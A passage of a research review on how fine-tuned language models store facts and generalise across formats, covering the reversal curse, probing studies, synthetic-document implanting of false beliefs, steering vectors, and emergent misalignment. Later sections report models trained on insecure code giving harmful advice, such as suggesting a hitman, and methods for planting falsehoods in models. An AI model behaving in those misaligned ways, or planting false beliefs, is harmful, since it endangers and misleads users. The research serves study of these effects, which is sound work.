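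Lin and colleagues attribute the results in both rows to the models' tendency to begin with names. A model that learned facts name first can take each name in the options, recall the description and compare it with the question, but starting from a name doesn't help if the model learned the description first. When the researchers asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models began with a name at least 70% of the time, even for facts learned in the other order. In one case, a model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed an underwater symphony, but it started with another name from the options and credited the symphony to that person.

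A model that writes out its reasoning can do something similar without any options. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, gave it examples of useful reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On questions that required combining two facts, the fine-tuned model did about as well as a model with all the facts in the prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts left out of the reinforcement learning. Adding written-out consequences to the training data for the first set did not help in this way on the second.

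Chaudhry and colleagues trained the model to produce all the celebrities' names without any description, so that the names that had only come first were no longer unfamiliar outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed on pure reversals, even with 16 attempts per question. Unfamiliar outputs therefore can't fully explain the reversal curse.

The reasoning model sometimes found the right answer by searching through names. Asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, it listed one celebrity after another, recalled what each was known for and rejected those that didn't match. Each check went from name to description, the direction in which the model had learned the facts. This method fails if the model never lists the right name or recalls the wrong description for it, and accuracy on a single attempt was low.

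## Is a fact stored once, or once for each way of asking?

Training on several formats can repair a failure to transfer in two ways. The model might store the fact once, in a form it can use for every format, or it might learn the fact separately for each format. Test scores in the trained formats look the same either way, but the model should be able to answer in an untrained format only in the first case.

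A model stores facts in its weights, since activations exist only while it processes a prompt. Researchers usually study storage indirectly, by measuring activations. This evidence is indirect because a model can use the same weights for two prompts and still produce very different activations.

### From biographies to questions

Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small transformers from scratch on the biographies of their 100,000 invented people. In the simplest version, each person had one six-sentence biography, and every biography gave the same kinds of facts in the same order, starting with the date of birth. The models learned these texts almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the rest. Pretraining had included everyone's biography, so the models only had to retrieve facts they had already learned, in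 a new format.

The models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of these correct answers were dates of birth, which directly follow the name in every biography. The models got 33% of those dates right. A larger model with 682 million weights also failed, even after reading every biography 1,350 times. Full fine-tuning taught the models nearly all the answers about the first half of the people but didn't help with the second half.

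Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. The training runs were equally long, so the gain came from variety rather than extra training. Training included no questions about the test people, so the models can't have stored these people's facts a second time in question form. They must have answered using information stored in their weights from the biographies.

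Mixing questions about half the people into pretraining also worked. With a single unvaried biography per person, accuracy on questions about the other half was 86.6%. The models first learned the answers to the training questions, then the matching biographies, and only then began to answer questions about people they knew from biographies alone. The mixture contained about four times as much question text as biography text, a much higher share than developers normally use in pretraining.

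### Reading the facts at the name

To explain these results, Allen-Zhu and Li probed the pretrained models in two ways before any fine-tuning on questions. In position-based probing, they ran the model on a biography and, just before each of the six facts, used a linear classifier to predict all six from the last layer's activation. If the classifier can predict Anya's employer right after her name, the model has linked the employer to the name. If it can predict the employer only at the end of the biography, the model may instead have learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied at MIT, works for Meta".

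With one unvaried biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. That jump means little, because the model computes its next word from the very activation that the probe reads. With five varied biographies, the probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly at the first position. The results for birth city show the steps between these extremes:

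| Biographies of each person | Correct answers to questions (all six facts) | Birth city readable at the first position |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| One, shuffled order | 4.4% | 19.2% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% | 44.6% |
| One wording, five orders | 70% | 58.0% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 96.6% | 100% |

In the second row, the probe improved while the answers got worse, but this apparent exception could come from the shuffling. Shuffling puts the birth city first in about a sixth of the biographies, and there the probe only has to detect the model's next word. In the rest, always guessing the most common city would be right 2.5% of the time. The probe would score about 19% overall even if the name carried no information about the city.

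Varying the order of facts in a biography probably helps because the model sometimes has to predict the city from the name alone. In a fixed order, the date of birth always comes before the city, so the model never needs to do this. When the researchers always placed one fact before another, such as the employer before the city of work, the second fact was much easier to read once the first had appeared.

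The other method, query-based probing, gives the model only a name followed by an end marker, and applies a linear classifier to the last layer's activation at that marker. The classifier's accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning can extract a fact only if pretraining has linked it to the name.

Neither probe is purely linear, because both also train a small low-rank change to the table that turns tokens into vectors. This makes the failures more convincing, since the probes couldn't recover the facts even with extra parameters to train. But it also makes query-based probing resemble the fine-tuning it is supposed to explain. Both methods start from a name, train a small addition to the model on some people and test it on others, so it isn't very surprising that their results agree. The probes also read only the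 last layer, so they could miss a city that an earlier layer encodes.

When the researchers changed the biographies, both the probe scores and the answers changed, which is good causal evidence that variety in the training text affects both. The link between the probe scores and the answers is correlational, because nobody altered the representation at the name to see whether the answers would change.

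### How far the biography result extends

A model can learn to tie a person's facts to their name from other people's biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people and fine-tuned on questions about these "celebrities". Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and the probes could detect their facts earlier in the text. Adding books and Wikipedia articles instead didn't produce this improvement, so the extra text had to resemble the original biographies.

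Later work supports parts of the result. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a separate team confirmed their findings on a pretrained Llama-7B. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained three small models on biographies and questions together, and the models scored around 80% on questions absent from the training data. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models trained on varied biographies again answered questions about single facts almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning on single-fact questions they were still at chance on questions that chain two or three facts.

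The benefit of rewording also depends on model size and batch size. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion weights when batches were small, but slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. Without paraphrases, performance peaked after about 20 exposures to the same text, then fell sharply as the model overfitted. Larger batches also prevented much of this drop, so paraphrases added little.

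Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They made pretrained language models memorise invented facts in a single, meaningless form, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] stood for "mother". After 20 passes over 100 such facts for each of five relations, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 36% of ordinary prompts correctly. They then trained it for one pass on half of the facts, using one ordinary prompt per relation, and accuracy on the other half reached 76%. For facts about authors, training on one fact with one prompt gave about 75% accuracy with new wordings.

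This may not contradict the claim that fine-tuning can't rescue facts learned by rote, though it seems to. The name always came right before the answer, with only the symbol between them, so the model had no other facts to tie the answer to. The same was true of dates of birth in the biographies, the only kind of fact that fine-tuning partly recovered. Qwen's pretraining data also covered many real people, which may have had the same effect as the celebrity biographies.

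Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning moved the activations for the symbol closer to those for the meaningful prompts. The held-out facts had never appeared with an ordinary prompt, so the model had apparently learned a new way to retrieve facts it had already stored. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can use one stored fact to answer differently worded prompts.

### When the question runs backwards

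Reversed questions are harder because a model given ordinary next-token training can almost never get from a description back to a name. Masked training can fix this by hiding some words in a sentence and training the model to fill them in, often using the words on both sides. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) asked whether a model trained this way stores one fact that works in both directions or a separate entry for each direction.

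They compared two kinds of masked training. One was the standard method for BERT, whose attention runs in both directions. The other kept a left-to-right model, Gemma 3 4B, but put a copy of each sentence with blanks in front of the full sentence, so that the model had to fill in the blanks as it wrote. For a test with abstract symbols, they trained small models from scratch instead. Many of the training facts appeared in both directions, to teach the models that the relations were reversible. The test facts appeared only forwards, as "A > B", and the models had to complete "B <" with A:

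| Facts | BERT-style masking | Left-to-right with masking | Masking that never hides A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense objects | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training stayed near 0% throughout. For the language-based facts, the two masking columns can't be used to compare the methods fairly, because BERT and Gemma differ in size, design and pretraining.

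The last column reports an intervention on the training signal. Having a word as context evidently isn't enough for a model to learn to produce it. A model that never had to fill in A didn't learn to produce A from B, even though both appeared in every example. Likewise, in the forward direction, a model that never had to fill in B couldn't complete "A >" at test time, although B had appeared throughout training.

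The models had learned more than that A and B go together. One of the nonsense facts was "femp are more dangerous than glon". When given the false beginning "glon are more dangerous than", the models never answered "femp".

### Distances and difference vectors

Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activity inside the MLPs at the position where the model has to produce the missing word. Averaged over 20 facts, the activity for "A >" was far from the activity for "B <" in both kinds of model. If a fact had one representation that ignored direction, the two should have been close.

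However, the two prompts require different answers (B for "A >" and A for "B <"), so we would expect some distance between their activity even if both drew on the same stored fact. A comparison with other facts is more useful, and it showed that the reversed fact was not notably closer to the forward one than other facts were.

Two distant representations could still be linked by a fixed rule. The researchers tested one such rule by subtracting the reversed fact's activity from the forward fact's:

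Δ = h(A >) − h(B <).

Coda-Forno and colleagues also subtracted the activity for other facts, which had the same A, had the same relation or were unrelated. They then used a linear probe to identify which differences came from true reversals. In the left-to-right models, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. In the BERT-style models, it mainly failed to distinguish them from facts with the same A. The researchers conclude that both kinds of model behave as if they had stored two entries, but caution that a nonlinear rule could still connect them.

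This test can also miss some linear rules. The probe can detect a constant shift from forward to reversed facts, but it can miss a rotation. Suppose that two forward facts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and that reversing a fact rotates its activity by 90°, to (0, 1) and (0, −1). A single rule then links each fact to its reverse, but the differences between them are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to zero. The differences between the two forward facts, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), also average to zero, so a logistic regression finds no useful direction and performs at chance.

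The measurements are also observational. Nobody edited the forward entry to see whether the reversed answer would change, which would test more directly whether the two are stored separately.

### One entry for each direction of recall

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and gradually replaces them with words, using context on both sides. In a simplified model with a single attention layer, the support that a visible word B at position j gives to the answer A at a blank position i is

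α(i, j) · Y(A, B).

The attention weight α depends on where the blank and the visible word are. The number Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A, regardless of their positions. Training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B), and the model can use the same number for the reversed prompt "B is ___".

In experiments with ten-token sequences, a one-layer masked diffusion model got 99.3% right in the trained order and 43.1% in the reversed order. A comparable left-to-right model got 99.8% and 0%. Jeon and colleagues then changed how the diffusion model handles positions. Reversed accuracy fell to 11.5% when they mixed position into the stored content, and rose to 99.8% when position only added a distance penalty to the attention scores. These interventions make the explanation fairly convincing for one-layer models. For LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, the researchers found only predicted signs,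 such as similar attention scores in both orders.

The two studies use "reverse" for different comparisons. Jeon and colleagues compare two prompts for A given B that differ in word order. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare a prompt for B given A with a prompt for A given B. In the one-layer model, the second comparison involves two different numbers, Y(B, A) and Y(A, B), which need not be equal. Both results are therefore consistent with a model that stores one entry for each direction of recall and reuses it across word orders.

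This would also explain why A must be hidden during training, since otherwise the model is never trained to predict A from B. Left-to-right training on "A is B" doesn't train this either. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that such training leaves the weights needed for the reversed question at zero.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the reversal curse occurs because transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and entangle it with others. In their experiments, a different design trained to predict representations overcame the curse without reversed data or attention in both directions. Storing a fact separately for each way of asking may therefore result from current designs and training methods, and other designs could avoid it.

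### Making a model believe something false

The invented biographies and nonsense objects don't conflict with anything a model has already learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied false facts that often do. They implanted 24 of them in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model first writes a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true. It then invents types of documents that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and writes and revises them. The researchers trained the target model with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared the result with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, which directly calculates a change to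 the weights of one MLP.

The tests looked very different from the documents. In one coding task, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F had to write software for a smart oven. In another test, it had to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models given the prompt or trained on the documents usually answered as if the false fact were true, except for some of the most absurd claims. Models edited with AlphaEdit rarely did.

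When Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and argued against the false fact in a four-turn debate, the prompted models often abandoned the fact, while most of the document-trained models defended it. A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained a model to accept any facts placed in a special section of its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the facts when a user pushed back over several turns.

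As with the biographies, variety mattered. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but used more kinds of instructions to generate them, the models' answers to direct questions about the fact hardly changed, but the models became much more likely to apply the fact in indirect tasks.

Some beliefs did depend on the format. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. How a model learns a falsehood matters too. When the researchers trained a model on chats whose system prompt told it to pretend that a false fact was true, it learned to give the false answers only when that prompt was present.

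### What the truth probes found

Slocum and colleagues fitted ordinary truth probes to layer 35 of the edited 70B models, using 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. They then applied the probes to questions with one answer that matched the false fact and one that matched the real fact. They counted an implanted fact as successful if the probe classified the false answer as true and the real answer as false.

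Document training usually passed this test, except for the most absurd facts. System prompting also passed, even though prompted models often gave up the same facts in debate. The probe may therefore detect what a model currently treats as true, but it can't show how firmly the model will hold it. When the models were given a new instruction to question what they had learned, probe scores dropped more for the prompted models than for the document-trained ones, in line with their behaviour.

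The results were also less clear when the statements appeared as ordinary chat answers, where the probes scored the implanted facts as only moderately true. The probes also made many errors on the unedited model, so they probably didn't transfer well to chat. The probe results don't show that the model represents an implanted fact the same way across formats, even though the fact influences its answers in many of them.

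A stricter test asked whether any trace separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. For this, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained linear probes to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested them on the remaining topic. They call this adversarial probing, because the probe learns to look for whatever gives the implanted falsehoods away:

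| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| News from after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Earlier news | Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

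The probes thus missed only the most plausible facts. When an implanted fact is about news from after the model's training data ends, the model has no older knowledge that contradicts it.

Slocum and colleagues describe the undetected facts as linearly indistinguishable from real knowledge, which goes slightly too far. Each probe was trained on other topics, so its failure shows that the signs of falsehood in those topics didn't generalize to the topic being tested. A direction that separates true from false on that one topic might still exist.

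### Why a detectable falsehood may still be believed

An adversarial probe will use any difference that improves its accuracy, even one unrelated to belief. For example, if the documents about false facts contained more exclamation marks, training might leave a trace of this in the activations. A probe could use that trace to identify the false facts even if the model treated them as true in every answer.

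The researchers implanted true facts to prevent this. The true and false facts both came from synthetic documents, so a probe that detected only synthetic training would misclassify the true ones. When the researchers left out the true facts, the probes caught more of the earlier news, so synthetic training evidently leaves a detectable trace of its own.

The control can't remove a difference between the two sets of documents. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder and found that one of the adversarial probes relied partly on features for false claims, as expected, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or conventional. Their synthetic documents also used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. The probe may have separated surprising claims from ordinary ones, and a model can represent a claim as both surprising and true.

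Behaviour doesn't answer the question either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that synthetic document fine-tuning makes it no easier to establish what a model believes. The model might be playing a role, or its belief might hold only in some contexts. The probe evidence is only correlational. Testing for a causal link would require altering the supposed truth representation and checking whether the smart-oven code, the budget estimate and the debate all change as a result.

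### What would count as a shared representation?

The biographies are the best evidence for a shared representation, because the facts become readable from the activations at the name, which appears in both biographies and questions. But one probe read activations from biographies and the other from isolated names, and neither read them from questions. The words before the name in a question may change the activations there, so the model may answer questions using a representation that the probes never measured.

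The reversal experiments suggest a limit to how far different questions can share one stored fact. A question that starts from the same name as the biographies can probably reuse what the model learned from them, while a question that asks for the name seems to need a separate entry. The false-fact results are loosely consistent with this. A topic like baking prompts the model to recall the 450°F claim in code, estimates and arguments, but training on 40,000 varied documents may well have taught it to recall the claim from many starting points, so success in all these formats doesn't require a single entry.

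Activation patching could directly test whether biographies and questions share a representation of a fact. Suppose activations from the biography of somebody born in Chicago were patched into the model while it answered a question about Anya's birth city. If the model then answered "Chicago", it could use the biography's representation to answer the question. If only activations from another question had this effect, the two formats would need different representations at that layer, even if the same weights produced them.

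## Why can narrow training change answers in formats it never covered?

When Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts by training on varied documents, the facts carried over to new formats. In other experiments, training on one narrow kind of example changed a model's answers in formats that look nothing like the training examples. Some of these models' answers even included claims that appeared in no training example.

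### Naming an unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and compass directions between known cities and places with code names. "City 50337" was Paris, and one training example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't rely on a close neighbour. It learned five such places at once, from about 5,000 examples each.

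When asked which city a code name stood for, the model was right 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. It also gave an average probability of 57% to the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses information that is scattered across its training data and absent from the prompt. No single example identifies the city, so this involves more than a change of format.

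In another task, the model learned 19 simple functions from input-output pairs in short Python programs, where each function had a random six-letter name. Afterwards, the model could write a correct definition for most of them, such as "divide by 3 and round down", but it struggled with functions that both multiply and add.

The model could also work out inputs from outputs, although the training data always gave the input first. This seems to conflict with the reversal curse, but Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to invert simple functions, while the link between an invented celebrity and a description is arbitrary.

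Putting up to 200 training examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found for celebrities. The model therefore probably learned during fine-tuning which city the code name stood for, rather than recalling its training examples and working out the city each time it answers.

A third task concerns the model's own behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, without labelling any option as risky. When the researchers asked the models to describe their predisposition in choosing between lotteries, the answer was "Risk-seeking", as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

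### One vector for many prompts

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes that fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector to the activations on every input. This vector points towards a concept, such as risk, that the base model already uses in many formats.

A toy example shows how training such a vector on one format could change answers in another. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The score for choosing the riskier lottery is the sum of the first two, and the score for answering "risk-seeking" is the sum of the first and third. If we train only an added vector, and only on lotteries, gradient descent moves it in the direction (1, 1, 0). At (1, 1, 0), the vector raises the lottery score by 2 and the self-description score by 1, although training never included a self-description. If the self-description score depended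 only on the third number, it wouldn't have changed.

The dot product (1, 1, 0) · (1, 0, 1) = 1 is the tangent kernel between the two prompts when we train only the added vector. Training transfers to a new format to the extent that answers in the trained format and the new one are sensitive to the same directions.

Wang and colleagues tested their account on Gemma 3 12B, first by training LoRA adapters on the MLP of a single layer. For risky and safe choices, an adapter on the best layer (22) did as well as adapters on all layers. Single-layer adapters in the early and middle layers also let the model identify the function 3x + 2, and those in a few middle layers gave it some success at identifying Tokyo.

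They then recorded the vectors that the adapter added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity of nearly every pair had an absolute value close to 1, so nearly all the vectors lay along roughly the same line, even though the adapter's rank of 64 allowed them to point in many directions.

This doesn't show how much of the vector the adapter adds at each position, or whether it adds or subtracts it. To test whether a fixed amount was enough, the researchers extracted the main direction, scaled it to the average length and added it to the model without the adapter. With this vector alone, the model could still identify 3x + 2, though less reliably than with the adapter.

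Finally, they froze the whole model and trained a single vector directly. On the three tasks above, these vectors did at least as well as the adapters. For risk, they added the vector at the last token before the answer, whatever the prompt. For cities and functions, they added it only at the tokens of the code name, which is more like giving the name a new meaning than shifting every response.

The vectors for risk and safety were often interpretable. When the researchers multiplied a safety vector by the model's output matrix, the highest-scoring words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several other languages. A vector for Tokyo gave no recognisable words.

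### Where this account is weak

For functions, vectors from different training runs had low similarity to one another, although we might expect repeated runs to find the same vector if training finds a concept the base model already represents. The vectors also differed from the obvious candidate, the average activation for the real concept minus the activation for the code name.

This doesn't refute the account. If two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along the same concept and nothing else in common, their cosine similarity is only 0.09. But the experiments don't identify such a shared component, and Wang and colleagues call their explanation a "fuzzy hypothesis".

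More seriously, models trained with adapters on all layers almost completely failed the tests on functions and cities, perhaps because they overfitted. The account therefore explains only a restricted kind of training that worked in Gemma, and GPT-3.5 may have learned differently. Each Gemma model also had only one city or function to learn, while GPT-3.5 learned 5 cities or 19 functions at once, and a single vector couldn't give each code name its own meaning.

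Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the tests to two more behaviours. One was writing insecure code, and the other was a game in which the model tries to make somebody say a secret word. They used rank-1 adapters on a single layer and measured how often the model correctly described its trained behaviour:

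| Trained behaviour | Adapter | Extracted vector | Directly trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 56% | 53% | 61% |

A rank-1 adapter's additions must lie along a line, so the informative result is that a fixed multiple works almost as well.

The directions for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. A vector from one task produced the right self-description in the other at most 22% of the time. Training therefore doesn't seem to strengthen a model's general ability to describe itself.

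*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the steering result for risk as evidence that models know their propensities partly through introspection. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes "risk" a more likely answer to any question about preferences. Asking the model about someone else's preferences would help distinguish these explanations.

The constant vector may also be partly a product of LoRA. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that students learn the teacher's steering vector, but that the effect is weaker and less consistent under full fine-tuning.

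### From insecure code to bad advice

Narrow training can also spread bad behaviour beyond the trained task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests, but it also gave harmful answers in ordinary conversation. For example, when a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman.

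The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The rate in the original study was lower, at 6%, on a broader set of 48 questions, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

Training on the same insecure code didn't have this effect if the user had asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the training data matters, as well as the code itself.

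Format still affected the results. The models gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked them to respond with Python strings or JSON, which are closer to the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had no chat training, it answered every question with code, so they could measure its misalignment only by placing the questions inside a programming task.

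### One direction or several?

If many harmful behaviours depend on the same feature, training that strengthens the feature for code could also affect conversation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to search for such features in GPT-4o. From 2.1 million latents, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly caused misalignment.

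Subtracting these ten latents made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. This is better evidence than the first result, because the researchers hadn't selected the latents for this effect. They named the strongest latent "toxic persona" because it usually responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data were bad, a level at which the models gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

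Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm, and different training data activated different combinations of the ten. The model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive combination. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identified a latent for the helpful assistant that fine-tuning had weakened. Steering with it reduced misalignment to below 1%. So several directions affect misalignment even in GPT-4o.

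Other evidence for a shared direction comes from Soligo and colleagues (2025). They found that a direction from one misaligned model could remove misalignment from others, according to the summary in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). But their models had all trained on bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from models trained on data in different formats:

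| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same tastes written as code | −0.12 |

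The directions are similar when all the datasets are conversational, but much less so when one is code. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. Without a comparison to a random direction, we can't tell whether the increase was specific to the insecure-code direction.

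These low similarities suggest that not all such training adds the same vector, but they don't rule out a smaller shared component, such as the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues also converted three datasets between advice and code while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. It fell whether they converted advice to code or code to advice, so some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself.

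Their other main finding is that the base model's activations can predict where misalignment will appear. They measured the distance from each test prompt to the average training prompt in the base model's activation space. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is, because they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

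A constant vector could produce this pattern if answers to nearby prompts are more sensitive to it. Alternatively, fine-tuning might add a larger vector on nearby prompts. Comparing how much activations change on nearby and distant prompts would help separate these explanations.

### Removing the direction during training

Nadaf tested whether a set of directions that exists before fine-tuning is necessary for misalignment. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf ran the same responses after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. The differences in activations gave four main directions for each of four subjects, and these overlapped far more across subjects than random directions would. Nadaf then intervened on the shared directions:

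| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the shared directions removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Original model with the shared directions added | Up to 45.4% |

Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The intervention therefore doesn't show that a model could learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so the finished model probably had other ways to produce harmful answers. The results also come from a single model. Training it on insecure code caused little misalignment, and training it on the educational version of the code caused at least as much.

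Fine-tuning may also leave other useful directions intact. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised the misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model partly reversed the change.

### Better reasoning from added vectors

Added vectors can also improve a model's answers. In 2025, Sinii and colleagues matched the gains from full fine-tuning on mathematics by training one vector per layer with reinforcement learning and leaving the original weights fixed. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues then trained a vector at one layer at a time to see what it did. Many single vectors recovered a substantial part of the gain, but none did as well as training vectors at every layer when the models sampled their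 answers.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original and fully trained models. No later layer could process it, so it could only change the scores of output tokens. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave the original model about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely but closed much less of the gap.

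A vector can therefore improve performance across many problems without representing anything as general as "reasoning". The vector may just start the model on a kind of answer it can already complete. Vectors at earlier layers worked differently, and the one at the second-to-last layer also acted through the final MLP.

### What a constant vector can't store

A constant vector could explain why training transfers across formats when the same shift is useful for many inputs. It could make a model more cautious in both lottery choices and self-descriptions, or make it adopt a harmful character in both code and conversation. It might also help a model write out an answer instead of choosing a letter, if the model already encodes the answer.

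Adding the same vector for every person can't explain how a model recalls thousands of separate facts. At the last layer, the vector raises the score for "Princeton" by the same amount for Anya, who was born there, as for somebody born in Chicago. At an earlier layer, its effect could vary between people, but only because of differences the model already represents, and a base model has no information about the birthplaces of invented people.

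A single vector is also too small to store a separate fact about each of Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 people. If it has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it can hold 65,536 bits. That is less than one bit per person, and even a choice between two equally likely cities takes one bit. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding that models can learn false facts without leaving an obvious trace in their average activations.

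The model could store separate facts by producing a different vector for each name. This would resemble the code-name experiments, in which a vector added at "City 12345" affects answers to several kinds of question, and would fit the finding that varied biographies make facts readable at a person's name. But the model would need a way to look up the right vector, and a vector at the name couldn't help with a reversed question that doesn't contain the name.

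## Does the pretrained representation decide how far fine-tuning generalises?

It is hard to test whether fine-tuning a large language model puts a new fact into a representation that the model can use to answer every kind of question, because nobody knows what the right representation of a person or a city would look like. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) therefore built a small world with a known map.

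The world contains 5,075 real cities. Each has a random code, such as c_4879, and two coordinates (ten times its longitude and latitude) that never appear in the training text. The text consists entirely of geometric questions and answers, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". There are seven tasks:

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Number |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Number |
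| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | 0 to 180 degrees |
| Compass | In which direction is one city from another? | One of eight directions |
| Inside | Is a city inside the outline of several others? | True or false |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline of several cities? | Number |
| Crossing | Do the lines between two pairs of cities cross? | True or false |

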